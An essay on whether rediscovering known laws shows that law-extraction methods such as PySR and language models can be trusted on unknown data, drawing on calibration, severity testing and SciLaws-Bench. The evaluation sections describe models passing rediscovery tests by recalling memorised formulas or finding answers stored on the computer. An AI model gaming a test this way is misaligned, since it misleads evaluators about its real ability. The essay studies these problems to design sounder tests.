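# Does rediscovering known laws show that a method can be trusted on unknown ones?

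## What a rediscovery test is and what it is asked to prove

A law-extraction method takes data, or a neural network trained on data, and returns a formula offered as a scientific law. Long before computers, people did this by hand. Johannes Kepler worked through thirty years of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations and found that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its orbital radius. The first programs to do this date from the 1970s, when Pat Langley's BACON recovered several simple physics laws from idealized data.

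The usual evidence that such a method works is a rediscovery test. The testers choose a law that scientists already accept, give the method data that obey it, and check whether the method finds the law. This is one kind of known-answer test, which is any test where the testers already know the right answer.

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, gave a network simulated observations of Mars and the Sun from Earth. They found that its internal variables were combinations of the planets' angles as seen from the Sun, which is roughly what Copernicus worked out. Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, extended that design to Newton's gravity, Schrödinger's wave mechanics and Pauli's treatment of spin. Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Newton*, recovered Newton's second law and the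 conservation of energy from 46 simulated experiments. Testers rely on known laws partly because they have had few new ones to show. *AutoNumerics-Zero* (2023), which used a similar search to find fast ways of computing mathematical functions, reported no known case of such a search finding a previously unknown physical law.

A method that rediscovers Newton's second law gives us a formula we already have. Such tests matter because people want to conclude from them that the method's next formula, for data nobody can explain, can be trusted.

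### Newton's law from the solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) tried to recover the law of gravitation from the motions of the real solar system. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the moons heavier than 10¹⁸ kg) from NASA's HORIZONS service, at 30-minute steps from January 1980 to January 2013. They trained on the first thirty years and validated on the last three. They call these data observations, which is slightly loose, because HORIZONS supplies an ephemeris, a table of computed values. Its makers fit equations of motion that already include gravity to telescope, radar and spacecraft measurements, then integrate the equations to produce the table.

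The method for getting a formula from the numbers was symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits them. Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in an equation whose form is fixed beforehand, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression also searches for the form. The program used here was PySR, which Cranmer (2023) describes in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*. PySR begins with many small random expressions. It repeatedly picks a few at random, copies the best of them and alters the copy, for example by swapping an operator or grafting in a piece of another expression. Every so often it simplifies the expressions and tunes their constants. It keeps the most accurate expression found at each level of complexity and outputs a list that runs from short and rough to long and accurate. A scoring rule or a person then has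 to choose from the list.

Lemos and colleagues judged this search too slow to run directly on the trajectories, and the data did not include the bodies' masses. They therefore put a neural network between the trajectories and the search.

The network represents each body as a node with one adjustable number and joins every pair of bodies, 465 pairs in all. For each pair, it computes a vector from the displacement between the two bodies and their two numbers. The program then applies two rules that training cannot change. It gives the vector to one body and the reversed vector to the other, which is Newton's third law. It then adds up the vectors arriving at each body and divides the sum by that body's number to predict its acceleration, which is Newton's second law, F = ma. With these rules built in, the vector can hardly be anything other than a force, or the number anything other than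 a mass. Training adjusts the network and the numbers together until the predicted accelerations match those in the data.

On the three held-back years, the network's relative error in acceleration was around 0.2%, but orbits computed from it drifted away from the true ones after several months. The learned masses were off by about 9% on average.

For the second stage Lemos and colleagues sampled 500 fresh inputs to the part of the network that computes the forces, recorded what it returned, and handed the table to PySR. They allowed four operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. PySR went through more than a hundred million expressions, and the one with the best score, which rewards accuracy gained per unit of added complexity, was

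F = −G · M₁ · M₂ · **r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies and r its length. This is Newton's law. The length of **r** on top cancels one of the three factors of r below and leaves the familiar inverse square. When Lemos and colleagues put this formula in place of the network and fitted the masses again, the average mass error fell to about 1.6%, and the simulated orbits came out as accurate as those from Newtonian gravity with the correct masses.

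The work by Lemos and colleagues is impressive, and they did not give the program the masses or the gravitational constant. But they did build in Newton's second and third laws and the assumption that forces act between pairs of bodies. They rotated the data at random during training so that no direction in space would be special, and they used spherical coordinates and logarithms of distance. They also gave PySR the distance r as a ready-made column. Without it, the search could not have written Newton's law of gravitation exactly, because computing a distance from coordinates takes a square root, and square roots were not among the permitted operations.

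Lemos and colleagues write that the rediscovery was possible only with such built-in assumptions, and that nobody can discover a theory without imposing some, which seems right. But all of the assumptions above were known to suit gravity before the experiment began. When the law is unknown, it is unclear where suitable assumptions would come from.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict orbits in simulated solar systems without building in any mechanics. It predicted orbits accurately even in systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it a little further to predict force vectors and ran symbolic regression on its predictions. The resulting force laws were nonsensical and differed for each sample of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law of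 gravitation when they applied it to an oracle, a comparison model with access to the true masses, relative positions and velocities. This study differs from that of Lemos and colleagues in more than the built-in mechanics, so comparing the two does not isolate how much Newton's second and third laws contributed to the latter's success. But the comparison makes it hard to credit that success to orbit data and symbolic regression alone.

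Smaller choices can also affect whether a method rediscovers a law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on simulated planetary motion arrived at a Newtonian model only when the experimenters cut its context, the past data it works from, to a length of two. Two suits Newtonian mechanics because a second-order theory needs a position and a velocity to predict what comes next, and two successive positions supply both. Someone looking for an unknown law would not have this reason to choose two.

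### The argument in three lines

In their conclusion Lemos and colleagues give the purpose of the work as "to confirm that known laws and hidden properties are discoverable with our method". In their abstract the same result is "a validation that our method can discover unknown laws and hidden properties". An argument has to carry the reader from the modest sentence to the ambitious one. Written out, it goes:

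1. The method recovered these known laws.
2. The unknown case is like them in the respects that matter.
3. So the method's answer in the unknown case is probably right.

The case for rediscovery tests is an argument from past performance, which most papers leave implicit. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for symbolic regression programs, states explicitly that an algorithm which reliably rediscovers known laws is a credible tool for discovering new ones.

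The first premise is a matter of record. The argument depends mostly on the premise that the unknown case is like the known ones, which researchers seldom defend. Kahlmeyer and colleagues partly address it with a benchmark that varies the noise, the number of data points and the range from which the points come, so that users can look up how a program performs on data like theirs. Users can't look up how it performs on a law like theirs, because they don't know the law. On a set of formulas from physics textbooks, Kahlmeyer and colleagues found that PySR recovered nearly all of those with one to three operators and almost none of those with more than thirteen. This suggests that PySR would probably find an unknown law with two operators and almost certainly miss one with fifteen, but nobody can count the operators in a law before finding it.

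Cranmer took more care than most over which known laws to use. He complained that the standard test formulas come with their physical constants filled in and with unrealistically tidy noise, so he assembled nine formulas that scientists had first found by fitting data, among them Hubble's law and Kepler's third. He used the original data for some and generated noisy data from the formula for the rest. PySR recovered seven of the nine in all five attempts, and missed Planck's radiation law and the Rydberg formula in all five. The test resembles the real job, which counts in its favor. But Cranmer claims only that an algorithm should be able to find such relations if scientists are to consider it useful. Recovery is then a requirement, and a program that meets it can still be wrong about the next dataset.

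Unknown laws may also differ from known ones, because scientists may have first found the laws that were simple or easy to test. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) allows for this in fundamental physics. It suggests that if AI systems could rediscover old theories but made no comparable advances on new ones, the reason might partly be that the remaining theories are too complex or out of reach of experiment.

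### Finding the law, and being right

People often draw two conclusions together from a good rediscovery score. The first is that the method will find a law if the data contain one, and the second is that any law it proposes is right. The first is a claim about cases where there is a law to find, while the second is about cases where the method proposes one.

A rediscovery test reports a method's recovery rate, which is the share of cases containing a law in which the method returns the right one. Medicine calls this sensitivity, the share of sick patients a test detects. A scientist with a new formula wants the method's predictive value instead, which is the share of its proposed laws that are right.

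They differ in how the method behaves when there is no law to find. A dataset may be mostly noise, the variable that matters may be missing from it, or the relationship may be too messy for any short formula. The false-proposal rate is the share of cases containing no law of the kind sought in which the method returns one anyway. There is good reason to worry about this rate with symbolic regression, because in any table of numbers some short formula fits better than the other short formulas, and the search will find it. Noise can mislead the search even when a law exists. *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes a "pseudo-equation trap", in which a wrong formula beats the true one because it fits the noise in the data.

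One of Cranmer's nine formulas is Bode's law, an eighteenth-century rule that gives the planets' distances from the Sun as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, in units of the Earth's distance. It fits well out to Uranus, but it gives 38.8 for Neptune, which is actually at about 30. Few astronomers now think of it as a law of nature. PySR returned it in all five attempts, and the benchmark counts those as five successes. That is fair enough if the question is whether the program can find what people found in the same data, but they look more like false proposals if the question is whether a formula that PySR proposes is a law.

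A test in which every case contains a law cannot measure the false-proposal rate, no matter how many cases it has or how hard they are. ERBench, an otherwise careful benchmark, has this limitation. Its secret test set has 1,000 formulas, and the best program in the first trials, again PySR, recovered 29% of them. But Kahlmeyer and colleagues define the task so that every dataset has an underlying formula, presumably a short one, so the benchmark does not show what PySR would do with a dataset that had none.

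Suppose researchers test a method on 20 known laws. It returns a formula for each, and 18 are right. Its recovery rate, the share of the laws it found, is 18/20, or 0.90. Its predictive value, the share of its proposed formulas that are right, is also 0.90. The two figures agree because every case had a law in it and the method always answered, and under those conditions they are easy to confuse.

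Suppose the makers now add 20 datasets with no law in them, and the method returns a formula for some number f of these. Its predictive value over all 40 cases is

18 / (20 + f)

If f is 0, that is still 0.90. If f is 10 it falls to 0.60, and if the method returns a formula for all 20 it is 0.45, so that more than half of what it proposes is wrong. The recovery rate is 0.90 in every one of these cases. (The two laws that the method got wrong in the original test are not false proposals in the sense defined above, since there was a law to find. They lower the recovery rate and the predictive value alike.)

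The method's makers never ran it on the lawless datasets, so nobody knows f. They now have a new dataset that no one in their field can explain, and the method has returned a short formula that fits it well and that nobody has seen before. In the rediscovery test, the method recovered 18 of 20 known laws. How far should they believe the new formula?

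## Checking an instrument on things already known

The best argument for believing the new formula is an analogy with scientific instruments. Physicists who build a new spectrometer, a device that splits light into its wavelengths, first try it on hydrogen, because they already know where hydrogen's lines fall. If the lines come out in the right places, the physicists have more reason to believe what the spectrometer shows for a substance that nobody has studied, and if not, they have good reason to doubt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists this kind of check, called calibration, among the main strategies for validating an experimental result. A rediscovery test looks like the same check applied to a computer program.

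### The grid and the dense bodies

The philosopher Ian Hacking gave a persuasive version of the argument in *Microscopes* (1983). Philosophers had long disputed whether microscopes show us real things, and Hacking replied with the example of the tiny metal grids on which biologists mount specimens. The makers draw a large grid, letter its squares, shrink the drawing photographically until the naked eye can barely see it, and deposit metal on the result. The shapes and letters they drew then appear under a dozen kinds of microscope, which form images by unrelated physical processes. To doubt that the metal is a grid, one would have to suppose that all these processes went wrong in the same way and that their shared error happened to match the drawing.

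This is a known-answer test, and it's hard to imagine a better one. But it does not settle whether the same microscopes can be trusted on a specimen that nobody made. Hacking's example is dense bodies, small dots that appear in blood platelets under a low-powered electron microscope. The name means only that they are dense to electrons. Biologists guessed that the dots mattered to the blood, but the microscope might have been producing them. An electron microscope could show a metal grid perfectly and still produce dots in a slice of platelet, which is a very different material. Hacking mentions that the globules that microscopists saw in living material, and were still arguing about in the 1860s, turned out to be artifacts.

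The biologists therefore checked the dots with a second kind of microscope. They fixed slices of platelet on a lettered grid and photographed them under the electron microscope. Then they stained the most striking specimens with a fluorescent dye and photographed them again under a fluorescence microscope. They used the letters to find the same square in both pictures, and the dots in it had exactly the same arrangement. One instrument passes electrons through the specimen, and the other records light that the stain gives off. Hacking thought it would be "a preposterous coincidence" for two such different processes to keep producing the same false pattern. His mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that the dots were artifacts, but he gave up the idea within five minutes of examining the pictures.

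The grid was used in this experiment to show that both pictures were of the same place. Skaer was convinced because two unrelated processes gave matching results for the unknown thing itself. Hacking does not treat even that as conclusive, and adds that microscopy needs biochemistry alongside it. Both pictures also came from the same slices, so the match rules out the electron microscope as the source of what they show, but would not by itself rule out the slicing.

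For a law-extraction method, the equivalent would be to run a second method that has little in common with the first on the unexplained dataset. Their agreement is stronger evidence when they share less. Suppose the invented method, which recovered 18 of 20 known laws and gave a wrong formula for the other two, also returned a formula for 16 of the 20 lawless datasets. Then 18 of its 36 formulas would be right, a predictive value of 0.50, so of every 100 formulas it proposed in such a mixture, 50 would be right and 50 wrong. Suppose a second method returns the same formula in 40 of the 50 right cases. If the two methods work very differently, they will seldom make the same mistake, perhaps in 1 of the 50 wrong cases. They then agree on 41 formulas, of which 40, or 98%, are right. If they share their operators, their preference for short formulas and their noisy data, they might make the same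 mistake in 20 of the 50 wrong cases. They then agree on 60 formulas, of which 40, or 67%, are right. All of these numbers are invented, but the gap between the two results comes only from how often the methods make the same mistake.

Vafa and colleagues did something like this when they used different samples of solar systems to extract force laws from their transformer, which was trained to predict orbits. The laws disagreed with each other, which was good evidence against those laws.

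### Weber's bars and the experimenters' regress

Calibration can itself become part of a scientific controversy. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, hung large aluminum bars in a vacuum and attached crystals that turned any vibration into an electrical signal. A passing gravitational wave, a ripple predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity, should make such a bar vibrate very faintly. Weber compared two bars in different places, looked for peaks at the same moment, and shifted one record in time to see how many peaks would coincide by chance. In 1969 he claimed to detect about seven peaks a day. Six other groups built detectors and found nothing. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* recounts that Weber found fault with all six experiments, and his own critics found fault with five of them.

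In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins drew a general problem from this dispute, which he called the experimenters' regress. To find out whether gravitational waves are reaching the Earth, physicists must build a good detector and look. A good detector is one that gives the correct result, but the correct result depends on whether the waves are reaching the Earth, which is what they want to find out. Collins contrasted this with a type of laser that was also very hard to build. The circle caused no trouble there, because a working laser could vaporize concrete and everyone could see whether it did.

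A law-extraction method applied to an unexplained dataset has the same problem as Weber's bar. The method is good if it returns the right law, but nobody knows the right law. A rediscovery test is meant to avoid this circularity by using a case more like the laser, where the right result is already known.

Weber's critics also sent electrostatic pulses of known energy into their bars to check whether the apparatus registered them, and they eventually persuaded Weber to do the same. The results suggested that their detectors were at least as sensitive as his. The pulse was a surrogate signal, a known input used in place of the unknown thing an instrument is meant to detect. Collins points out that using a surrogate assumes a "near identity of effect" between it and the real signal. This assumption is normally too obvious to mention, but here physicists could question it, because an electrostatic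 pulse pushes on one end of a bar, while a gravitational wave acts on the whole bar. One researcher objected on these grounds and tried to calibrate his bar with the gravity of a small rotating bar.

Weber's objection was different. He and his critics used different programs to pick signals out of the noise, and Weber's could not find the calibration pulses. He argued that his program was better at detecting the real waves, which must therefore be longer than the calibration pulses. This is consistent, but it assumes that the peaks his program found were gravitational waves. Collins thinks Weber could have held out longer if he had refused the electrostatic calibration altogether.

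### Whether a surrogate is good enough

Allan Franklin, a philosopher and historian of physics, thinks the physicists had good reasons for rejecting Weber's claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he co-wrote lists them. The critics had exchanged data and programs with one another, and they still found nothing when they ran Weber's preferred program on their own data. Weber had admitted a programming error that generated spurious coincidences between his two detectors, and he had reported coincidences between records made four hours apart. Two separate detectors could have supported an argument like the one for the dense bodies, but Weber compared their records using a single faulty analysis.

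Collins has replied that he never claimed the critics were irrational, or that replication is impossible. He claims that the calibration ended the argument only because the physicists accepted limits on how they could interpret it. He also relied on interviews in which they judged one another's experiments partly by the size of the laboratory or the prestige of the university. Feiten notes that this evidence is weak because scientists may use bad criteria when good ones are available. Franklin grants, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that the gravitational-wave case is not typical. In most experiments, he says, the surrogate is plainly adequate, and where it isn't, physicists work hard to make it so. Collins and Franklin both seem to accept that a calibration is only as good as the likeness between the surrogate and the real signal, but they disagree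 about whether evidence can establish that likeness.

Rediscovering known laws can sometimes show that a method can be trusted on unknown ones, judging by the history of the 17-keV neutrino in Franklin's *Doing Much About Nothing* (2004). In 1985 a physicist named Simpson measured the energies of electrons from decaying tritium and saw a kink in the spectrum, which he attributed to an unknown heavy neutrino that appeared in about 3% of decays. Five other teams published searches that year and found nothing. Simpson replied that their analyses could have hidden the kink, and he later reduced his own estimate of its size. Some of the experiments that found nothing also needed an arbitrary correction to the shape of the spectrum, which could have masked a small kink. The experimenters had to show that they would have seen the neutrino if it existed.

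A team at Caltech covered a tenth of its detector with thin aluminum foil. Electrons lose energy in the foil, and the team expected this to imitate a heavy neutrino appearing in 1% of decays. A kink appeared, but the best fit put it at 2.5%, and its shape was not quite what a neutrino would produce. Franklin thinks it is fair to question whether the apparatus would have detected a 1% effect. A team at Argonne National Laboratory did better by mixing a little carbon-14 into its sulfur-35 source, which bent the spectrum slightly, and analyzing the data as though the sulfur were pure. The team calculated from the misfit that carbon made up 1.4% of the decays, and a separate measurement gave 1.34%. The team pointed out that this smooth bend was harder to detect than the sharp kink a heavy neutrino would cause. It found no heavy neutrino with the pure source.

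The Argonne surrogate is convincing because it was harder to detect than a real heavy neutrino would have been. The team could know this because they had a theory of how a heavy neutrino would change the spectrum. People who test law-extraction methods can choose very hard known laws, but they can't tell whether these are harder to find than the unknown law they are looking for.

A rediscovery score tends to combine two questions, how often a method finds what is there and how often it proposes something false. The Argonne test answered only the first, by showing that the apparatus would not miss a neutrino. Weber and Simpson had claimed to find something, and their mistakes were false proposals. Simpson even found his kink in the data of a team that had reported none, by fitting a narrow band of energies around the place where he expected it. The physicist Morrison showed that this choice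 of band had turned a small statistical fluctuation into a signal. Testing Simpson's analysis on a real kink would not have exposed the error, but testing it on a spectrum with no kink might have. Surrogates do sometimes help against false finds, and Franklin mentions one that helped cast doubt on a reported magnetic monopole. But a new formula from a law-extraction method could be a false find like Simpson's, and a rediscovery test, like the Argonne test, shows only that the method can recover what is there.

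### Showing that a technique works without a standard

Calibration against a known answer may not be the only way out of the regress. In the early twentieth century Mikhail Tswett separated plant pigments by washing them through a column of powder, where different pigments travel at different speeds and form colored bands. Other chemists disputed what the technique showed about chlorophyll. In *Calibrating Chromatography*, Livengood and Edwards (2022) argue that Tswett showed the technique to be reliable by appealing to material facts about the substances that both sides already accepted, without a standard calibration experiment or a theory of how the technique worked.

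If Livengood and Edwards are right, people defending an extracted law might argue in a similar way. They might start from facts about the system that everyone in the field accepts, such as which quantities could influence which, and show that the method's behavior makes sense only if it has found the real relationship. But Livengood and Edwards limit their conclusion to "the special case of chlorophyll". Tswett's argument depended on what chemists knew about that material, and someone with an unexplained dataset usually knows much less.

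### When a check carries over

The simplest case of calibration is one that *Calibration* (2013) analyzes in detail, an equal-arm balance. Someone who checks a balance with known weights can then weigh a stone and believe the answer. Three conditions make this reasonable:

1. The same causal process handles the known input and the unknown one. Gravity pulls on the stone as it pulls on the brass.
2. That process does not depend on what the right answer is. The beam tips the same way whatever the owner expects.
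3. The unknown input lies within the range of the known ones. The stone is heavier than the lightest weight and lighter than the heaviest.

Law-extraction methods meet these conditions unevenly. A program such as PySR runs the same code on Newton's law and on an unknown law, but the code is only part of what produces the formula. Lemos and colleagues also chose the built-in laws of motion, the inputs and the permitted operations, and they would have to choose again for data about cells or ocean currents. The program passed the test with a set of choices that suited gravity, and with other choices it is a different instrument. The testers could make the test more like checking a balance by fixing every setting beforehand and using the same settings afterward, though a method with fixed settings would probably recover fewer laws.

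The requirement that the process not depend on the answer is easiest for lenses to meet, because the glass doesn't change according to what a grid looks like. A language model may fail it, because its training text almost certainly includes Kepler's laws and it may reproduce them without using the data at all. PySR has no store of published formulas, so it is more like a lens, but the people who run it can be influenced by the answer they expect. Einstein and de Haas, measuring a magnetic property of the electron, stopped looking for errors when their value matched the one they expected, and later measurements settled on a different value. The physicist Morpurgo, searching for particles with a fraction of the electron's charge, at first measured charges of every size. He moved the plates of his apparatus further apart until he got only whole charges, then reported that fractional ones did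 not appear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends him, since strong earlier evidence showed that charge comes in whole units and an apparatus that failed to show this was not working. That seems right, but people who adjust a law-extraction method until Kepler's law comes out are using their knowledge of the answer, and on an unexplained dataset they won't know when to stop adjusting. One remedy is to keep the answer from the people doing the analysis, as physicists have done by hiding false signals in gravitational-wave data.

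The Argonne team stayed in range by measuring how their detector responded to electrons of known energy at 127, 160 and 167 keV, which nearly spanned the region where they were looking. Earlier experiments with sulfur-35 had measured the response at lower energies and extrapolated. Scientists can similarly measure the noise and number of points in a dataset beforehand and check that a method has worked under the same conditions. They can't measure the length of an unknown law beforehand, and length mattered most in Kahlmeyer and colleagues' results on textbook formulas.

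A formula also covers more than an instrument reading. A chain of physical events links an electron microscope's image to its specimen, and the image is about that specimen. A law-extraction method gets its data through a similar chain but, unlike a scale weighing a stone, it then has to choose among formulas, several of which may fit equally well. The formula it chooses applies to cases nobody has measured.

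None of this makes calibration circular. Boyd argues in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021) that useful calibrations use a signal other than the one the experiment is looking for, and rest on earlier procedures and tentative assumptions that later results can correct. Good rediscovery tests fit this description. Their tentative assumption is that the next law will be like the known ones, and it may go uncorrected until someone checks the new law by other means.

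### Trust from a track record

Some philosophers would say that this asks for too much, and that a good enough record justifies trust on its own. PySR went through more than a hundred million expressions on its way to Newton's law, and nobody could follow them all. Computer simulations also have too many steps for any person to check. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that researchers still have good reason to believe a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable. They call this view computational reliabilism and adapt it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine with one that an unreliable machine produced by luck. Only the cup from the reliable machine gives much reason to expect another good one tomorrow.

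Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- checks that it solves its equations correctly and matches measurements
- agreement among different models
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself

A rediscovery test mostly checks whether a method's results match measurements. A history of the method's use would have to come from earlier cases where the answer was unknown. That history should include unsuccessful uses because reliability, in Goldman's sense, is a tendency to produce a high proportion of true beliefs relative to false ones. This is closer to predictive value than to recovery rate, and a list of rediscoveries does not show it.

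They also say a process that is reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. This is the same assumption as Collins's near identity of effect, and it needs the same defense. Unlike Goldman, they ask researchers who rely on a checking procedure to give reasons for thinking the procedure is reliable. This leads to a chain of justifications, and they admit they cannot say where it ends.

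Durán (2025) extends computational reliabilism to machine learning. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three major challenges to using it as a framework for trusting machine learning in science. One alternative is to look inside the algorithm and base trust on what is found there. Durán, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology*, objects that this also starts a regress, presumably because whatever reveals the inner workings needs its own justification.

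The generality problem, an older difficulty for every kind of reliabilism, also applies to law extraction. The process that produced a result can be described more or less broadly, and its track record depends on the description. Described broadly, the new formula in the invented example came from a program that has recovered 18 of 20 known laws. Described more narrowly, it came from that program running on data from a field where it has never been tried, with settings chosen by people who did not know the answer, and that process has no track record.

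## Deciding how hard the test was to pass

The invented method's rediscovery of 18 out of 20 known laws is good evidence only if a worse method would probably have scored lower. It might not have, because a language model that remembers the famous laws could do as well as a program that worked them out from data.

### Severity

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has built an account of evidence around this worry. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, says that data warrant a hypothesis only when two conditions hold:

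1. The hypothesis agrees with the data, which means that it passes the test.
2. If the hypothesis were false, it would very probably not have passed so well.

The severity of the test is the probability in the second condition. The term comes from Karl Popper, though Mayo thinks he never worked the idea out adequately.

A rediscovery score settles the first condition. Settling the second also requires an estimate of how the method would have scored without the ability its makers claim.

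How hard a test was to pass depends on the claim being tested. Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws into their network, but not how the force falls off with distance. A method that could not learn this from data would probably have returned some other exponent, so their success is a fairly severe test of the claim that the method can find a force law when the mechanics are built in. It doesn't test whether the method can discover the mechanics, because the network would have obeyed the second and third laws whatever the data.

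Mayo adds that sincerely looking for flaws is not enough, and that severity measures how well a claim has been probed, not how probable it is. She also thinks that a good track record over many uses is necessary for severity but does not guarantee it.

### Passing without using the data

The most obvious way to pass a rediscovery test without inferring anything is to remember the formula. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models can do this. The models received the names, units and typical ranges of each problem's variables, but no data, and had to write the standard formula. Reproducing a published formula this way is called cold recall. On AI Feynman, a collection of textbook physics formulas that researchers often use to test symbolic regression, ten OpenAI models recalled 58.8% of the formulas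 on average, and GPT-6 recalled 76%. GPT-6 could therefore pass about three-quarters of a rediscovery test based on AI Feynman without using the data.

A program like PySR has no published formulas to recall, but there are other ways to pass:

- The units of the variables may determine the formula. If a pendulum's period depends only on its length and the strength of gravity, it must be proportional to the square root of length divided by gravity, because no other combination of the two gives a time.
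- The testers' choice of inputs and operations may leave few formulas to choose from.
- People who know the answer may adjust the settings until it appears.
- A method that can run code may find the answer stored on the computer. Huang and colleagues blocked their models from reading files or using the network to prevent this.

Some of these are legitimate. Scientists often reason from units, and it is useful for a method to do the same. But a success that came from the units is not evidence of what the method can do with data.

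### What one success is worth

Suppose that the invented method uses a language model to propose formulas, so that it might be recalling laws instead of inferring them from data. The evidence that one success provides is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(success, if the method infers) / P(success, if the method only recalls)

To update on the success, multiply the earlier odds that the method infers by this ratio.

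A method that infers laws might recover a known one 90% of the time, which would fit a record of 18 out of 20. A method that only recalls them might do equally well. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.9 = 1 for each success and 0.1/0.1 = 1 for each failure, so the whole record leaves the odds that the method infers unchanged.

The testers can do better with an altered law, which is a known law that they have changed on purpose, so that remembering the original does not give the answer. They might simulate a universe in which gravity weakens with the 1.5 power of distance instead of the square. Suppose a method that infers recovers 60% of altered laws, because they are harder without help from memory, while a method that only recalls gets 10% by lucky guesses. All of these numbers are invented:

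| | Success rate if it infers | Success rate if it only recalls | Ratio after a success | Ratio after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known law | 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Altered law | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.44 |

If the odds that the method infers were even before the test, one success on an altered law raises them to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. One failure lowers them to 4 to 9, or about 31%. The altered law is a more severe test of the claim that the method infers, because a method that only recalls has a 90% chance of failing on it, compared with 10% on the known law.

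The 6 to 1 odds are about what kind of method this is. The odds that its next formula is right are different, because they also depend on the method's false-proposal rate.

The ratios for several laws can be multiplied only if the successes are independent given each explanation. For example, if we already knew that the method only recalls, learning that it had passed on one altered law should not change our estimate of its chances on the next. If this condition holds, three successes with a ratio of 6 each give 6 × 6 × 6, or 216.

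The assumption of independence can easily fail. Suppose the testers made all three altered laws by changing an exponent, and the 10% success rate arises because one recalling method in ten routinely tries nearby exponents. That method passes on all three laws, so the chance of three successes from a recalling method is 10%, rather than the 0.1% that independence would give. If an inferring method's successes are still independent, its chance of three is 0.6³, or 21.6%. The ratio of these two chances is about 2, which is lower than for a single success, because an inferring method would usually miss at least one of the three laws and a recalling method that tries nearby exponents would miss none. Testers can reduce this problem by altering laws in many different ways.

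Mayo objects more generally to taking a high likelihood ratio like these as good evidence when the two hypotheses don't cover all the possibilities. She discusses an example in which someone sees one white swan and compares two hypotheses, that 90% of swans are white and that all swans are black. The ratio in favor of the first is infinite, but one white swan hardly rules out all the other percentages.

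A method might also combine recall with inference, starting from a published formula and using the data to choose among variations on it. Such a method could do about as well on altered laws as one that starts from the data alone, so the test would hardly distinguish the two. The difference could matter a lot for the unexplained dataset, since the method that varies published formulas will succeed only if the unknown law resembles one of them.

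### SciLaws-Bench

Huang and colleagues took their recall measurements while building SciLaws-Bench, a benchmark of 118 problems from ongoing research in six disciplines. They drew on 381 papers, 291 candidate laws and about 8 million data points. They kept a problem only if a paper gave an established formula for it, the data were public, and at least one published formula beat a naive baseline. They tested fourteen language models, giving each up to 30 turns and the ability to run Python code.

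Each problem comes in two versions. In the first, which has no hidden right answer, the models get real data and try to fit it better than the best published formula does. In the second, the models have to recover an altered law from a simulator.

Huang and colleagues built each simulator in several steps:

1. AI agents proposed structural changes to a published formula, and a judge picked one for its simplicity, its physical plausibility and its consistency with the source problem. In one case the change added a term to a formula for earthquake shaking, to account for energy that the ground absorbs over distance.
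2. They fitted the coefficients of the altered law to the real data.
3. They took the noise from the real data's deviations from the law and scaled it down where necessary, so that the law accounted for about 90% or more of the variation.

The models started with no observations. They chose which inputs to try, in at most ten rounds, and could collect roughly as many data points as the original training set contained. A language model then graded the structure of each submitted formula on a five-level scale. Recovering the published formula earned 0.5, and recovering the whole altered law earned 1.

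Huang and colleagues ran the cold-recall test on all 118 problems to find out which original formulas the models already knew. They gave each model five attempts at each formula and counted it as recalled if at least three attempts had the right structure. All fourteen models recalled the formula for 11 problems, only some did for 61, and none did for 46. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall rate, at 44.1%. These formulas are much less familiar to the models than the textbook ones. The ten models that recalled 58.8% of the AI Feynman formulas recalled only 28.3% of these.

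Models found the published part of the altered law more often when they could recall the original. They found it in 92% of attempts on the 11 problems that every model could recall, and in 61% of attempts on the 46 that none could. But they recovered the full altered law in 12% to 13% of attempts whether or not they could recall the original. This is good evidence that altering a law prevents models from recovering it by recall alone. If they had been getting the new terms from memory of the original formula, they should have recovered the full law more often on the problems where they remembered it.

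All fourteen models recovered the published form of the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration, but none recovered the full altered version. A test on the published form would have given every model a perfect score on this problem.

Results varied widely between models. GPT-6 recovered the full altered law on 42% of all problems and on 39% of those that no model could recall, while the much older GPT-4o-mini recovered none. So the low average does not show that language models can't find new structure. Huang and colleagues used a medium setting for every model with adjustable reasoning effort, and the best models might do better at a higher one. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most published formulas, but its average structure grade on altered laws was 59%, compared with 72% for GPT-6.

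The figure of 12% to 13% is approximate, because a difference of one level in grading can turn a near miss into a full recovery. Five experts regraded 135 of the submissions and agreed exactly with the judge on only 66.7% of them, although the judge was within one level of the experts' verdict on 98.5%. The experts disagreed with one another about as much as they did with the judge.

The 61% is also hard to interpret, because cold recall measures only what a model can reproduce without seeing data, which is probably less than what it knows. A model might fail to produce a formula from the variables' names but remember it after seeing a curve of the right shape. So the 61% could mean either that models often infer published formulas they don't know, which would be impressive, or that they often recall the formulas once they see the data.

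### Other altered laws

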